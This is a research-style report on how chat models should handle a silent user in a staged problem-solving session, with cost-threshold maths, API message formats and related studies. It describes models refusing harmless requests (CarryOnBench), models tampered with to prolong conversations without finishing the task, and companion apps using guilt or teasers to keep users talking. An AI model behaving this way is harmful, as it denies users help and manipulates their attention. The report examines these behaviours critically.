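To find the stages, they trained a hidden Markov model, which treats each message as the product of an unseen state. Here the states were stages, and the model could stay in one or move to the next but never go back. Nobody told it what the stages were. It had to find five sets of typical words that would explain the messages in order, and the results are easy to recognise:

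1. Introductions ("hi", "name", "brings").
2. The texter introduces the problem, and the counsellor asks questions and shows sympathy.
3. They explore the problem, especially the other people involved.
4. They look for things that could help, such as writing or music.
5. They wrap up ("goodnight", "thanks", "anytime").

In conversations of 40 to 60 messages, the more successful counsellors got through the early stages faster, particularly the second, and spent more of the conversation on problem solving. Althoff and colleagues suggest that the extra time on problem solving could be one reason for the counsellors' success. This seems to directly support a model that advances promptly.

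The two groups picked conversations from the queue in much the same way and faced a similar mix of problems, and the analysis gave successful and unsuccessful conversations equal weight. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still a correlation, because nobody assigned counsellors at random to move quickly or slowly. The difference could easily come from the texters instead, since one who explains the problem clearly gets through the second stage quickly and may also be easier to help. There is a hint of this in the data. When Althoff and colleagues matched conversations with nearly identical openings, the more successful counsellors' texters had still written slightly longer first explanations, 12.1 words or word-like units against 10.7.

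Skill could also explain both the speed and the good outcome. In those matched conversations, the more successful counsellors wrote longer replies and checked their understanding more often, with phrases like "that sounds like..." in 12.6% of replies, compared with 4.1% for the less successful counsellors. A counsellor who understands the problem sooner can move on sooner. If so, telling a less skilled counsellor, or a language model, to hurry through the second stage would make them faster without helping them understand the problem.

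The stage timings also help little in predicting how a single conversation will turn out. When the researchers added the length of each stage to their earlier measures, their accuracy in predicting whether a texter would feel better rose from 0.553 to 0.561, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They measured stages in messages, not minutes, so the result doesn't show what a good counsellor did when a texter stopped replying.

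In the text counselling conversations, the closest case to a stalled user is a texter whose first explanation is very short. Conversations that began this way were less likely to end well. All the counsellors wrote longer messages than the texter in response, and the more successful ones did so by a wider margin. If that carries over to an "I see" from Dana, a fuller reply that shows what the model has understood so far is probably better than "Would you like more time?"

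### Waiting after a question

Teachers tend to wait too little. In the early 1970s the science educator Mary Budd Rowe analysed more than 300 recorded lessons and found that teachers typically gave pupils about one second to begin an answer, then reacted or moved on about 0.9 seconds after the pupil had answered.

Rowe then trained teachers to wait at least three seconds in both places. In *Wait-time and Rewards as Instructional Variables* (1974), she reported that pupils gave longer answers, left fewer questions unanswered and volunteered more ideas. Kenneth Tobin reviewed later studies in *The Role of Wait Time in Higher Cognitive Level Learning* (1987) and found similar changes in classroom talk, along with some gains in achievement, when average waits passed three seconds. The extra time seems to help most with questions that need thought, while a faster pace may suit drills and simple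 recall better.

Rowe's second pause, after the pupil answers, is the most relevant to Dana. A pupil who has given one answer will often think of a better one, unless the teacher immediately says "Good, now let's move on." A model could make the same mistake by moving on as soon as Dana lists a third option. But this research concerns silences in which a pupil has something to answer or add, so it isn't a reason to keep waiting once the task is finished and nobody has asked anything.

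Interviewers use the same effect on purpose. In a silent probe, the interviewer stays quiet after an answer, perhaps with a nod, until the other person says more. Therapists do this too. *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* describes an analysis of couples' therapy in which silence was one of several ways to get a client to expand on something.

In *Research Methods in Anthropology*, a standard textbook, H. Russell Bernard recommends the silent probe but calls it risky. If the person has finished and is waiting for guidance, the silence becomes awkward and the interviewer may lose credibility. That is more or less Dana's situation. Unless she has more to say, the interviewer looks less competent the longer the silence lasts. Silence is also less useful to a text model, since much of the pressure to speak comes from another person's physical presence.

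### An agent that pauses on purpose

In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot designed to use these habits. They began with ten counselling videos from YouTube and found 289 moments where the timing of the listener's response seemed to matter. They sorted these into five types of timing, carried out through eight strategies.

| Type | Strategy | When the listener uses it | Silence | Share |
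|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reflective silence | Recognize | The speaker wants a feeling acknowledged | 1–2 s | 21.5% |
| Facilitative silence | Reconfirm | The speaker is vague or contradictory | 2–3 s | 27.3% |
| Facilitative silence | Re-engage | The speaker trails off | 2–3 s | 4.2% |
| Empathic silence | Reposition | The speaker seems stuck in blame or hopelessness | 5–6 s | 4.2% |
| Empathic silence | Reconsider | The speaker states a rigid belief | 2–3 s | 5.9% |
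| Empathic silence | Resonate | The speaker is absorbed in an emotion | 3–15 s | 5.9% |
| Holding space | Holding | The speaker keeps returning to something very painful | 3–16 s | 2.1% |
| Immediate response | Resolve | The speaker asks for information or advice | 0 s | 29.1% |

Most of these are silences by the listener, not by the user as in an empty turn. The exception is Re-engage, which covers a speaker who says "Hmm" and stops. The listener waits two or three seconds, then offers an unfinished phrase, such as "So...", for the speaker to complete. This invites the speaker to continue the old subject, so it would suit Dana if she had a fourth option in mind, but it wouldn't get her to the comparison.

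The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. After each message from the user, it chose one of the eight strategies, waited for the matching time and replied. While it waited, the user saw a status line such as "reflecting quietly". Fifty people took part, half with this version and half with one that answered as fast as it could. Everyone talked through a career problem and a relationship problem, playing a character from a short story.

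People rated the pausing version as more human-like, smoother and more interactive in both conversations. In the career conversation, they rated its listening 5.74 on a seven-point scale, against 5.05 for the other version, and their trust in its goodwill 5.45, against 4.73. Neither difference was significant in the relationship conversation. Trust in its competence didn't differ significantly in either conversation, which makes sense, since the same model wrote the replies for both versions.

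Jiang and colleagues also report that people disclosed more to the pausing version, because they used more emotional words and more first-person pronouns. Both counts are totals for the whole conversation, and people who used the pausing version also took more turns, which would raise the totals anyway. The reported p-value for emotional words also doesn't match its test statistic. With 25 people in each group, the published statistic would give a p-value of about 0.37, but Jiang and colleagues report 0.04. Missing chat logs could explain the mismatch, but they say that they excluded nobody.

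Some of the benefit may have come from differences other than timing. The pausing version was also told to reframe negative thoughts, ask reflective questions and suggest breathing exercises, and its status line made the wait look thoughtful. All the participants came from East Asian cultural backgrounds, where, as Jiang and colleagues point out, silence can be a sign of respect or careful thought.

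Some participants disliked the pauses. One found the slowness irritating and wondered whether the system was broken. Another forgot what they had meant to say next. Users can mistake a chatbot's silence for a technical fault, which clients wouldn't do with a therapist, so a chatbot has to pause more carefully than a person does.

After 60 seconds without a message from the user, this chatbot sends a short check-in based on the conversation so far, such as "I'm still here if you want to continue." That would reassure Dana if she were still thinking. If she were waiting for the model to start the comparison, she would learn only after a minute that she needed to send another message. Jiang and colleagues tested the pacing system as a whole, so their results don't show whether the check-ins helped or whether a minute was the right length of wait.

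## Choosing between waiting, checking in and advancing

Before running any model, a tester should decide which reply to each silence counts as right. Otherwise, the tester will tend to favor whichever reply reads best, and "Take all the time you need" reads well almost anywhere, even when it is the wrong reply.

The right reply depends on how likely Dana is to be ready for the next stage and how bad each mistake would be.

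### The threshold for acting

The standard method for deciding whether to wait, check in or advance comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. It described LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

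The same reasoning works for Dana's silence. Let *p* be the probability that she is ready for the next stage. There are four possible outcomes, because the model can advance or wait and Dana can be ready or not, and each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for her. The expected utility of each reply is the average over the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(\text{advance}) = p\,u(\text{advance, ready}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{advance, not ready})$$

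$$EU(\text{wait}) = p\,u(\text{wait, ready}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{wait, not ready})$$

Advancing gets more attractive as *p* rises, and at some threshold *p\** the two replies are equally good. Setting the two lines equal and solving for *p* gives

$$p^* = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Here *C_F* is how much worse off Dana is after a false advance, where the model advances when she isn't ready, than if it had waited. *C_M* is how much worse off she is after a missed advance, where the model waits when she is ready, than if it had advanced.

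Suppose a false advance has a penalty of 3 and a missed advance has a penalty of 1. The threshold is 3/(3 + 1), so the model should advance only if Dana is at least 75% likely to be ready. At 60%, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for advancing and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for waiting, so waiting is better even though she is probably ready.

Only the ratio matters, so penalties of 30 and 10 would give the same answer. A tester can choose the penalties by asking how many needless waits would be as bad as one interruption. Three is a guess for an ordinary problem-solving session, and people who know the setting can probably improve on it.

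### Adding a check-in

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wanted. Suppose a check-in carries a loss of 0.3 whether or not Dana is ready, because she has to read and answer it. The expected losses are now *p* for waiting, 0.3 for checking in and 3(1 − *p*) for advancing. Waiting has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 30%, checking in when it is between 30% and 90%, and advancing when it is above 90%.

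In general, a check-in is the best reply when *p* lies between *c*/*C_M* and 1 − *c*/*C_F*, where *c* is the penalty for checking in. With these numbers, it stops being useful once *c* reaches 0.75, because waiting and advancing both have an expected penalty of 0.75 at the value of *p* where they tie.

Checking in is best over a very wide range, from 30% to 90%, so a model that checked in at every silence would often be right. The range is this wide partly because a check-in has the same cost whether the user is thinking or ready. Horvitz gives a question a separate utility for each state of the user, and a check-in probably bothers someone who is thinking more than someone who is ready. With costs of 0.5 for a thinking user and 0.2 for a ready one, the range shrinks to about 38% to 93%. Repetition narrows it more. By the third check-in in a row, Dana has already ignored two, so another is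 more annoying and less likely to get an answer. If its cost has doubled to 0.6, checking in is best only between 60% and 80%.

When a user didn't answer its question, LookOut waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer when the user was more likely to want the service, and also when it detected a "hmmm" or an "uh", which Horvitz treats as signs of thinking. A typed "hmm" from Dana should be read the same way, so it is a stronger reason to wait than an "ok" would be. Horvitz also found that people who received longer emails wanted more time before LookOut offered to help. A chat model may not be able to tell how much time has passed, but it can see how long its last message was, and silence after five paragraphs could easily mean that Dana is still reading.

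The model can also advance more gently. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. With Dana, the model could similarly say, "Here are the three so far, with room for a fourth. Which would cost you the most in lost pay?" If she has another option, she can add it without feeling that the list has closed. If that lowers the penalty for a false advance from 3 to 1, the threshold above which advancing is the best reply falls from 90% to 70%.

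### Estimating whether the user is ready

A tester who writes the script may know that Dana has a fourth option in mind, but the model has only the conversation, so the right response should depend on what the conversation shows. Scoring against the hidden fact would penalise a model for a sensible reply that happened not to fit it.

LookOut learned its probabilities from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. Few testers will have that many labelled silences, but they can ask several experienced counsellors or teachers to read the conversation up to the silence and estimate the chance that the user is ready. The raters shouldn't see any model's reply first, or they may choose an estimate that justifies the reply they like.

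Raters' estimates will differ, but the test can allow for this. If they run from 80% to 95%, the best reply changes from checking in to advancing within that range, so the tester can accept both. At 85%, the expected loss is 0.45 for advancing and 0.30 for checking in, a small difference. At 40%, the expected loss for advancing is 1.80, six times that for checking in, so advancing would be the right reply only if the raters were badly wrong.

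### What changes the costs

The costs in this table are illustrative, but the percentages follow from them.

| Situation | False advance | Missed advance | Check-in | Wait below | Advance above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary session | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% | 90% |
| Dana asked the model to set the pace | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% | 70% |
| Dana is very distressed | 9 | 3 | 0.3 | 10% | 97% |
| Little time left | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 10% | 90% |
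| Little time left, and a check-in uses it up | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 20% | 80% |

Horvitz points out that time pressure lowers the threshold for acting, because a system that fails to act does more harm when the user is rushed. This holds when the system can only act or wait. Once the model can also ask, the boundary between checking in and advancing depends only on how much harm a check-in and a false advance do. If missed advances become more harmful, waits turn into check-ins, but the threshold for advancing stays at 90%. Time pressure lowers that threshold only if it makes the check-in itself more harmful, as it would if Dana's shift began in five minutes.

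Moving on too soon and offering too little both do more harm when the user is vulnerable. A distressed person who is rushed can feel unheard, and silence or a stock phrase is worse for them than for someone choosing between accounting classes. If both harms count three times as much, the model should check in almost every time, ideally with a reply that shows what it has understood so far.

Whether Dana can undo the step also matters. She can easily return from the comparison to the list by typing "one more thing". If the next step were to send the college an email, or to close the session while she was upset, a false advance would be far more harmful. A tester should also treat false advances as more harmful for users who dislike direction, since research on reactance suggests that they do worse with directive therapists.

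Who chose the structure also matters. Dana might have asked for five stages, or the company that built the service might have imposed them. If she asked for them, she probably expects the model to open the next one, so a missed advance leaves her without something she wanted. In a user-led process, nobody has set a next stage, so the model should wait or ask an open question. Choosing a stage for the user would be a mistake, however ready they were to talk about something new.

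### Does agreeing to the stages settle it?

Suppose Dana accepted the five stages at the start. One could argue that these calculations are fussy because she has already given the model permission to lead, much as a student who enrols on a course doesn't expect to approve every exercise. She came to a structured session so that someone else would look after the structure, and asking her permission before each stage hands that job back to her.

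The usual reply is that agreeing to a process doesn't mean agreeing to its pace. Dana agreed to compare her options after listing them. Her silence isn't evidence that she has finished the list, and if she hasn't, her agreement doesn't cover moving on to the comparison.

The reply is right about what Dana agreed to, but her agreement doesn't justify asking her every time. It changes the penalties for mistakes but not the probability. She knows that a comparison is coming, so an early move surprises her less, and she expects the model to make it, so a missed advance frustrates her more. If both mistakes now have a penalty of 2, the model should wait below 15% and advance above 85%, a modest change from 30% and 90%. It still shouldn't advance at 50%.

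The model can do better by also getting agreement on the pace. It could begin with "I'll move us on when a stage looks finished. Type 'wait' if you need longer." If Dana accepts, the objection becomes much stronger, and the second row of the table applies. A false advance can still do some harm, because she agreed before she knew which stage would be difficult, and someone absorbed in a thought may not stop to type "wait".

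### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. The rules mostly concern requests and tasks, so applying them to a user's silence takes some interpretation.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document containing its rules, around five values, including human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that compared Dana's options and picked one while she was quiet would finish the session quickly but do badly on human agency.

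An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific, requiring a model doing a multi-step task to stay within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to pause for approval. The model can't go beyond this scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and it should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. The rule is about actions in the world, such as booking flights, but Dana's opening agreement could take the same form, with the five stages as sub-goals and a list of the moments when the model must stop and ask.

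The same edition warns against asking too often, because people who have to confirm every trivial step get used to confirming everything. If Dana has typed "yes" to four check-ins, her fifth "yes" is weak evidence that she is ready.

OpenAI also covers messages with no instructions, such as a pasted error message. The model should work out what the user probably wants and offer a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where needed. This is close to the gentle advance with room for a fourth option. In another example, a developer has told the model to tutor a ninth-grader using only hints, and the pupil demands the full solution. The model should keep to hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. A structure set by the developer therefore still applies when the user types nothing, though it doesn't show that the user is ready for the next part.

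In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older passages are probably still a fair guide. The guidance on side effects should be checked, though, because OpenAI revised it in October.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), the company's description of how Claude should behave, asks the model to consider what the user wants now, what they ultimately want and what they have a right to decide for themselves. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, this is dialogue initiative without task initiative. Applied strictly to Dana, this approach would favour pointing out that the list looks complete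 and letting her decide whether to go on.

But Askell and Carlsmith also count it as a fault if Claude checks in more than necessary on simple tasks, and they insist that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. Both companies would probably accept a gentle advance when Dana seems ready, but they would object to a model that made her decision for her. Neither position settles whether the model should advance at 70% or at 90%, so the tester still has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake.

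### Helping the user finish, or keeping them talking

Taking the initiative can also keep a user in a conversation longer than is useful. Suppose the model replies to Dana's silence with "There's one thing about Saturday classes that most students miss. Want to hear it?" She would probably answer, and a measure that counts replies would record a success. But the model has withheld the useful part to get her to reply again. If the fact matters to the comparison, the model should tell her.

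Developers have started to correct this habit. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes*. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and accept reliance on it that the person would endorse on reflection. A tester can apply that standard by asking whether Dana would still want the reply if she knew why the model sent it.

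Endless questions can have the same effect as teasers. In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) use the term "turn amplification" for a model consistently prolonging a conversation without completing the task. They measured this by giving models questions from two ordinary benchmarks, one of general requests and one of school maths problems. After each reply, a judge model decided whether the assistant had fully answered the original question, correctly or not. If it hadn't, the judge model played the user and wrote the next message, either just answering the assistant's questions or also pressing for a complete answer. The score was the number of assistant turns needed to finish.

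Four unaltered models almost always answered straight away, taking between 1.0 and 1.1 turns on average. When Coalson and colleagues tampered with the models to make them seek clarification, the average rose as high as 9.9 turns. Each reply still looked harmless on its own, so the problem showed only across the whole conversation. The same is true of a model that answers every silence with a polite check-in.

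The low starting figure offers little reassurance about structured dialogues, because the models were small open ones with 3 to 22 billion parameters and every conversation began with a clear question. Coalson and colleagues were also worried about attackers running up a company's computing costs, not about a company trying to hold its users' attention. Their way of counting is still useful. A counselling session may properly take 40 turns, so the total is not a useful measure, but a tester can count the turns a model spends in a stage after the user has met that stage's goal.

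### Messages to users who have left

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a commercial reason to write to users who have gone quiet. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message people first. Meta confirmed that a bot would do this only if the user had started the conversation and sent at least five messages within the previous 14 days, and that it would stop if its first follow-up got no reply.

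Stopping after one unanswered message is a sensible rule for any service, but it doesn't restrict what that message is for. If Dana had asked for a reminder, "Did the college say yes to the recordings?" would help her. "I've been thinking about you" would also follow the rule, but it would bring her back for no reason connected to her class.

Research on goodbyes suggests why companies might be tempted to have a model message users who go quiet. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of farewells with tactics such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In their experiments, these tactics increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The result may not carry over fully to silence,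 because someone who says goodbye shows more clearly that they want to leave than someone who stops typing. But it does show that a user's reply is poor evidence that the message was good for them.

Neither of the American laws on companion chatbots, New York's (in effect since November 2025) and California's (since January 2026), bans a follow-up message to a user who has gone quiet. They mostly deal with other risks. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires reminders that the companion isn't human at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, and California requires reminders to take a break for users the company knows to be minors. New York's definition of a companion does mention unprompted questions about emotions. An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against encouraging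 more use, but legislators removed that part.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Repeated messages meant to make a vulnerable user feel guilty might fall under the ban, but a single "I miss you" probably wouldn't. Testers therefore can't assume that a follow-up is good just because it is legal.

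### Dana's session, filled in

The table below applies the method to ten silences in Dana's session. The probabilities are invented, and in a real test raters would supply them. The penalties are 3 for a false advance, 1 for a missed advance and 0.3 for a check-in. A false advance in the fourth stage instead carries a penalty of 6, because it would mean treating a decision as made when Dana hadn't made it. In the last row, advancing means ending the session, because opening a new topic would only prolong it.

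| Stage | Just before the silence | Chance she is ready | Cost of waiting | Cost of checking in | Cost of advancing | Right response |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Name the problem | The model asked what happens on Tuesdays | 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.70 | Wait |
| Name the problem | Dana confirmed the model's summary | 95% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Advance: ask for options |
| List the options | The model asked for a fourth option | 25% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.25 | Wait |
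| List the options | Dana was silent once already after that question | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | Check in |
| List the options | Dana had no more ideas, and the model summed up the three | 95% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Advance: start comparing |
| Compare them | The model asked Dana to look up the Saturday timetable | 5% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.85 | Wait |
| Compare them | Dana liked the recordings but hadn't discussed Saturday | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.50 | Check in |
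| Choose a step | Dana wrote "maybe I'll email the college" | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.40 | Check in |
| Choose a step | Dana decided to email the college on Monday | 98% | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.12 | Advance: review the plan |
| Review | Dana confirmed the plan | 97% | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.09 | Advance: end the session |

Such a table can be checked by scoring a model that always responds the same way. Over the ten silences, the right responses have a total expected penalty of 1.81, compared with 5.95 for always waiting and 13.41 for always advancing. Always checking in totals only 3.00, which is too lenient for a model that never advances the dialogue. If the penalty for each check-in is 0.1 higher than for the one before, the total for always checking in rises to 7.50, which is worse than always waiting. The three check-ins in the table are still the right responses, and the best total rises only to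 2.11.

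## Writing the silent turn

After deciding how a model should respond to each of Dana's silences, a tester has to represent those silences in text. A program sends a chat model a list of messages, each with a role (user, model or system) and some content. A voice system can react to a timer, but a text model needs a message, and a silence has no content to put in one. Anything the tester writes instead gives the model a little information that the silence would not.

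| Form | Example | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Nothing at all | The user sent a blank message |
| Space | One blank character | The same, if the space survives |
| Ellipsis | "..." | The user typed three dots, perhaps trailing off or showing annoyance |
| Bracketed note | "[no reply for 60 seconds]" | The user is silent, and for how long, though the note arrives as the user's own words |
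| System message | "The user has sent nothing for 60 seconds." | The same fact, from whoever runs the service |
| Minimal reply | "I see." | The user is present and has nothing to add |
| Unscripted turn | Whatever the simulated user writes | Anything, including a new topic |
| Second model turn | Two model messages with no user message between | The model is still speaking |

If the test is for a particular product, the best silent turn is a copy of what that product sends its model when a user goes quiet. Otherwise, a bracketed note or a system message is safest, because both make clear what has happened. Leaving the turn to an unscripted simulated user is riskiest, because it may write a paragraph instead of staying silent, as may have happened in *PsychePass*.

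### Which forms get through

Anthropic's programming interface for Claude rejects blank messages. In a forum post titled *Error*, a developer quotes the response to an empty string: text "must be non-empty". A message containing only a space also fails, because the interface requires "non-whitespace text", according to an error quoted by rabi (2026), a programmer fixing the same kind of fault in another program.

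The tester will notice an error, so a bigger risk is that another program changes the message list before it reaches the model. *fix(provider): filter empty text content blocks for Bedrock* (zerone0x, 2026) describes software that deletes empty text before sending a request to Anthropic, and proposes doing the same for Amazon's Bedrock, which also rejects empty text. If the software deletes Dana's blank turn, the list ends with the model's own last message.

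According to Anthropic, Claude models that support a feature called prefill then continue from the end of that message as if it were unfinished. Models without prefill return an error, which *Discourse AI*, a forum thread about Claude 4.6, quotes as "The conversation must end with a user message." Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an agent-building framework that prevents this error by automatically adding a user message. A tester using this framework could think they were testing silence when Claude was answering the added message.

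Adding a second model turn right after the first can also lose the silence. Anthropic combines consecutive messages from the same role, so "That gives us three options" followed by "Are you still there?" reaches Claude as one message.

Testers have more control over open models, which they can run themselves. A chat template turns the message list into one long text, with markers to show where each turn begins and ends. An empty user turn can be an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one. But templates can also alter or reject messages. Llama 3's template strips spaces from both ends of a message, so a message containing only a space becomes empty, and Gemma 3's rejects two consecutive turns from one speaker. Testers can check for such problems by printing the final text before running anything. With a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is to log each request as it leaves the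 tester's own software.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* lists nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, that accept system messages partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* specifies that a system message with content must come straight after a user turn or a model turn that ends in certain tool results. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* gives the same rule for Bedrock. When a user has gone quiet, the last turn is normally the model's, so Claude would reject a system message on its own, and the tester has to put some sort of user turn before it. OpenAI allows several system messages in a conversation, according to a reply in the forum thread *Multiple system messages?*, but that doesn't establish where they can go.

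A message's role also affects how much authority its text has. Claude treats user messages as coming from the end user and system messages as coming from the company running the service, whose instructions take precedence. Anthropic advises developers to phrase system messages as facts instead of commands that override the user. This is especially important in a silence test, because a command such as "Move to the next stage" gives the model an instruction, so the turn is no longer empty. A factual message such as "The user has sent nothing for 60 seconds" leaves the model to decide what to do.

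### Three message lists for Dana's session

The three lists below start with the same system instruction: "This is a problem-solving session with five stages: name the problem, list the options, compare them, choose a step, and review." Dana then writes, "I work Tuesday evenings and keep missing my accounting class." The model replies, "So your shift clashes with the class. What could you do about it?" Dana answers, "Swap the shift, ask for recordings, or move to the Saturday class. I can't think of anything else." The model writes, "That gives us three options."

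| Form | Fifth message | Sixth message |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed note | User role: "[no reply for 60 seconds]" | None |
| Note and system message | User role: "[no message]" | System role: "The user has sent nothing for 60 seconds. The application wrote the text in brackets." |
| Minimal reply | User role: "Okay." | None |

All three follow Anthropic's placement rules. Dana has run out of ideas and the model has summed up, so the model should start the comparison. To make a matching case where the model should wait, the tester can delete "I can't think of anything else" and end the fourth message with "Can you think of any others?" The minimal reply should then be "Hmm", because "Okay" is an odd answer to that question.

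### "Hmm" and "I see" in CarryOnBench

CarryOnBench, introduced in *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), has a good method for writing minimal replies. The benchmark tests whether a model that refuses a harmless request that sounds harmful will help once the user explains. In its 5,970 simulated conversations, the user follows a set sequence of moves, such as explaining the purpose, pushing back or rephrasing the request. Two of the moves add no content. A "delaying" move holds the floor ("Hmm, let me think about how I want to phrase this"), and a "backchannel" move acknowledges the last message ("I see, okay").

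Gemini 3 Flash wrote each user turn from the conversation so far and a prompt for the chosen move. The prompts for the two empty moves limit the turn to one short phrase, with no new information, questions, challenges or repetition of the request. The backchannel prompt also excludes "Great!" and "Perfect!" as too enthusiastic. A tester could use nearly the same prompts to keep a simulated Dana from moving the session forward.

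A "hmm" is a stronger reason to wait than an "okay", though. In Dana's session, a model that advanced after both would be wrong at least some of the time.

Zheng and colleagues had three people rate the naturalness of each of 421 simulated turns. At least two of the three raters judged 82.1% of the turns natural, and all three judged only 2.6% unnatural. But agreement between raters was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.057, and one rater found only 11.9% of turns natural while another rated all of them natural. The ratings also pool every kind of move, so they don't show whether people found the "hmm"s and "I see"s convincing.

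Models gave less useful information after the empty moves. Usefulness is the share of a checklist of harmless, relevant facts that a reply covers. It fell about 15 points below a model's average after a delaying move and 16 points below after a backchannel, compared with 7 points after pushback or rephrasing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models treat a user who pauses to think as "more suspicious than one who pushes back", but the scores are weak evidence for suspicion. The best reply to "let me think" is probably "Take your time", which covers nothing on the checklist, so the low score could also come from politeness.

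CarryOnBench also compares conversations in which the user clarifies their purpose with conversations in which they don't. The second group doesn't test silence alone, because it mixes the empty moves with pushback and rephrasing, in which the user is still trying to get an answer. The benchmark also can't show what a model does when a user stays stalled, because it never ends a conversation on an empty move, never puts two in a row and allows at most two per conversation.

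### What models read into a silence

An ellipsis is useful because it marks silence in written dialogue that models have been trained on. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) uses it to test whether models can infer what a silent person means. In one of its 50 silence questions, A asks B for help moving house at the weekend, and B replies "...". The model has to choose the best of five interpretations, which here is that B is indirectly refusing.

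Models averaged 45% on interpreting silence, compared with 91% for people. GPT-4o scored 38%, but 82% when speaker B answered indirectly in words, such as "Oh, my legs hurt." In the three models whose errors Eo and Lim analysed, more than half of the mistakes were vague descriptions that did not interpret the silence, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." Only a minority reversed its meaning.

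The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. The test also differs from Dana's session in two ways that newer models wouldn't change. The models picked interpretations of other people's conversations from a list, rather than replying to a silent user. Their instructions were also to assume that both people were taking part in good faith, so every silence had a hidden meaning to find, while Dana's may have none. A model that did well on this test could still wrongly decide that her "..." meant she disliked all three options.

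### Whether models notice elapsed time

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a chat model doesn't track a wait and can learn about one only from the next message, through a stated time or perhaps the message's length. The tester therefore has to state in the turn how long the silence lasted, though models don't always use this information well.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which earlier information might have gone out of date, checking whether each model looked it up again when people thought it should. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, and with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. A short reminder to be aware of elapsed time made little difference, but training on similar examples helped a lot.

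The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may use the number of turns as a rough measure of time. If so, a model could treat three empty turns in a row as a longer wait than one turn labelled "three minutes".

More recent models can work out that a date has passed and still give advice that ignores it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, had users return to a conversation 30 or 120 days after an appointment and ask how to plan their evening. Four of the five models answered nearly every direct question about dates correctly. But among replies where the model had checked a clock, 42 of 92 still treated the appointment as upcoming. In a wider set of 346 replies with visible reasoning, 116 noted that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare for the appointment.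 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no such mistakes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them most of the time.

Putting today's date in the prompt cut the number of outdated replies from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Stating that the appointment had passed cut it from 73 to none in 123. These gaps lasted weeks, but the result probably also applies to Dana's one-minute silence. "No reply for 60 seconds" is therefore better than two timestamps that the model has to subtract.

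In *TIME*, Das (2026) took the timestamp approach further by training models to understand a "tick", a user turn that contains only a date and time. In the paper's example, the model gets a tick the morning after a late study session, wishes the user good morning and offers more help. The training raised the largest model's score from 37 to 65 out of 100 on a 77-scenario test of reasoning about time. Das designed the test alongside the training, and it doesn't measure whether a model opens the next stage of a session. A model without this training might also mistake a tick for a date the user typed by accident.

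### Checking for misreadings

A model might respond to a blank turn with "Your message seems to have come through empty. Could you send it again?" This is reasonable because people do press send by accident, but it doesn't show whether the model would lead. These replies need their own category, because counting them as check-ins would make the model look more attentive than it is. The tester can then repeat the same silence with a system message explaining it. If the model now starts the comparison, the unexplained blank was what kept it from leading before.

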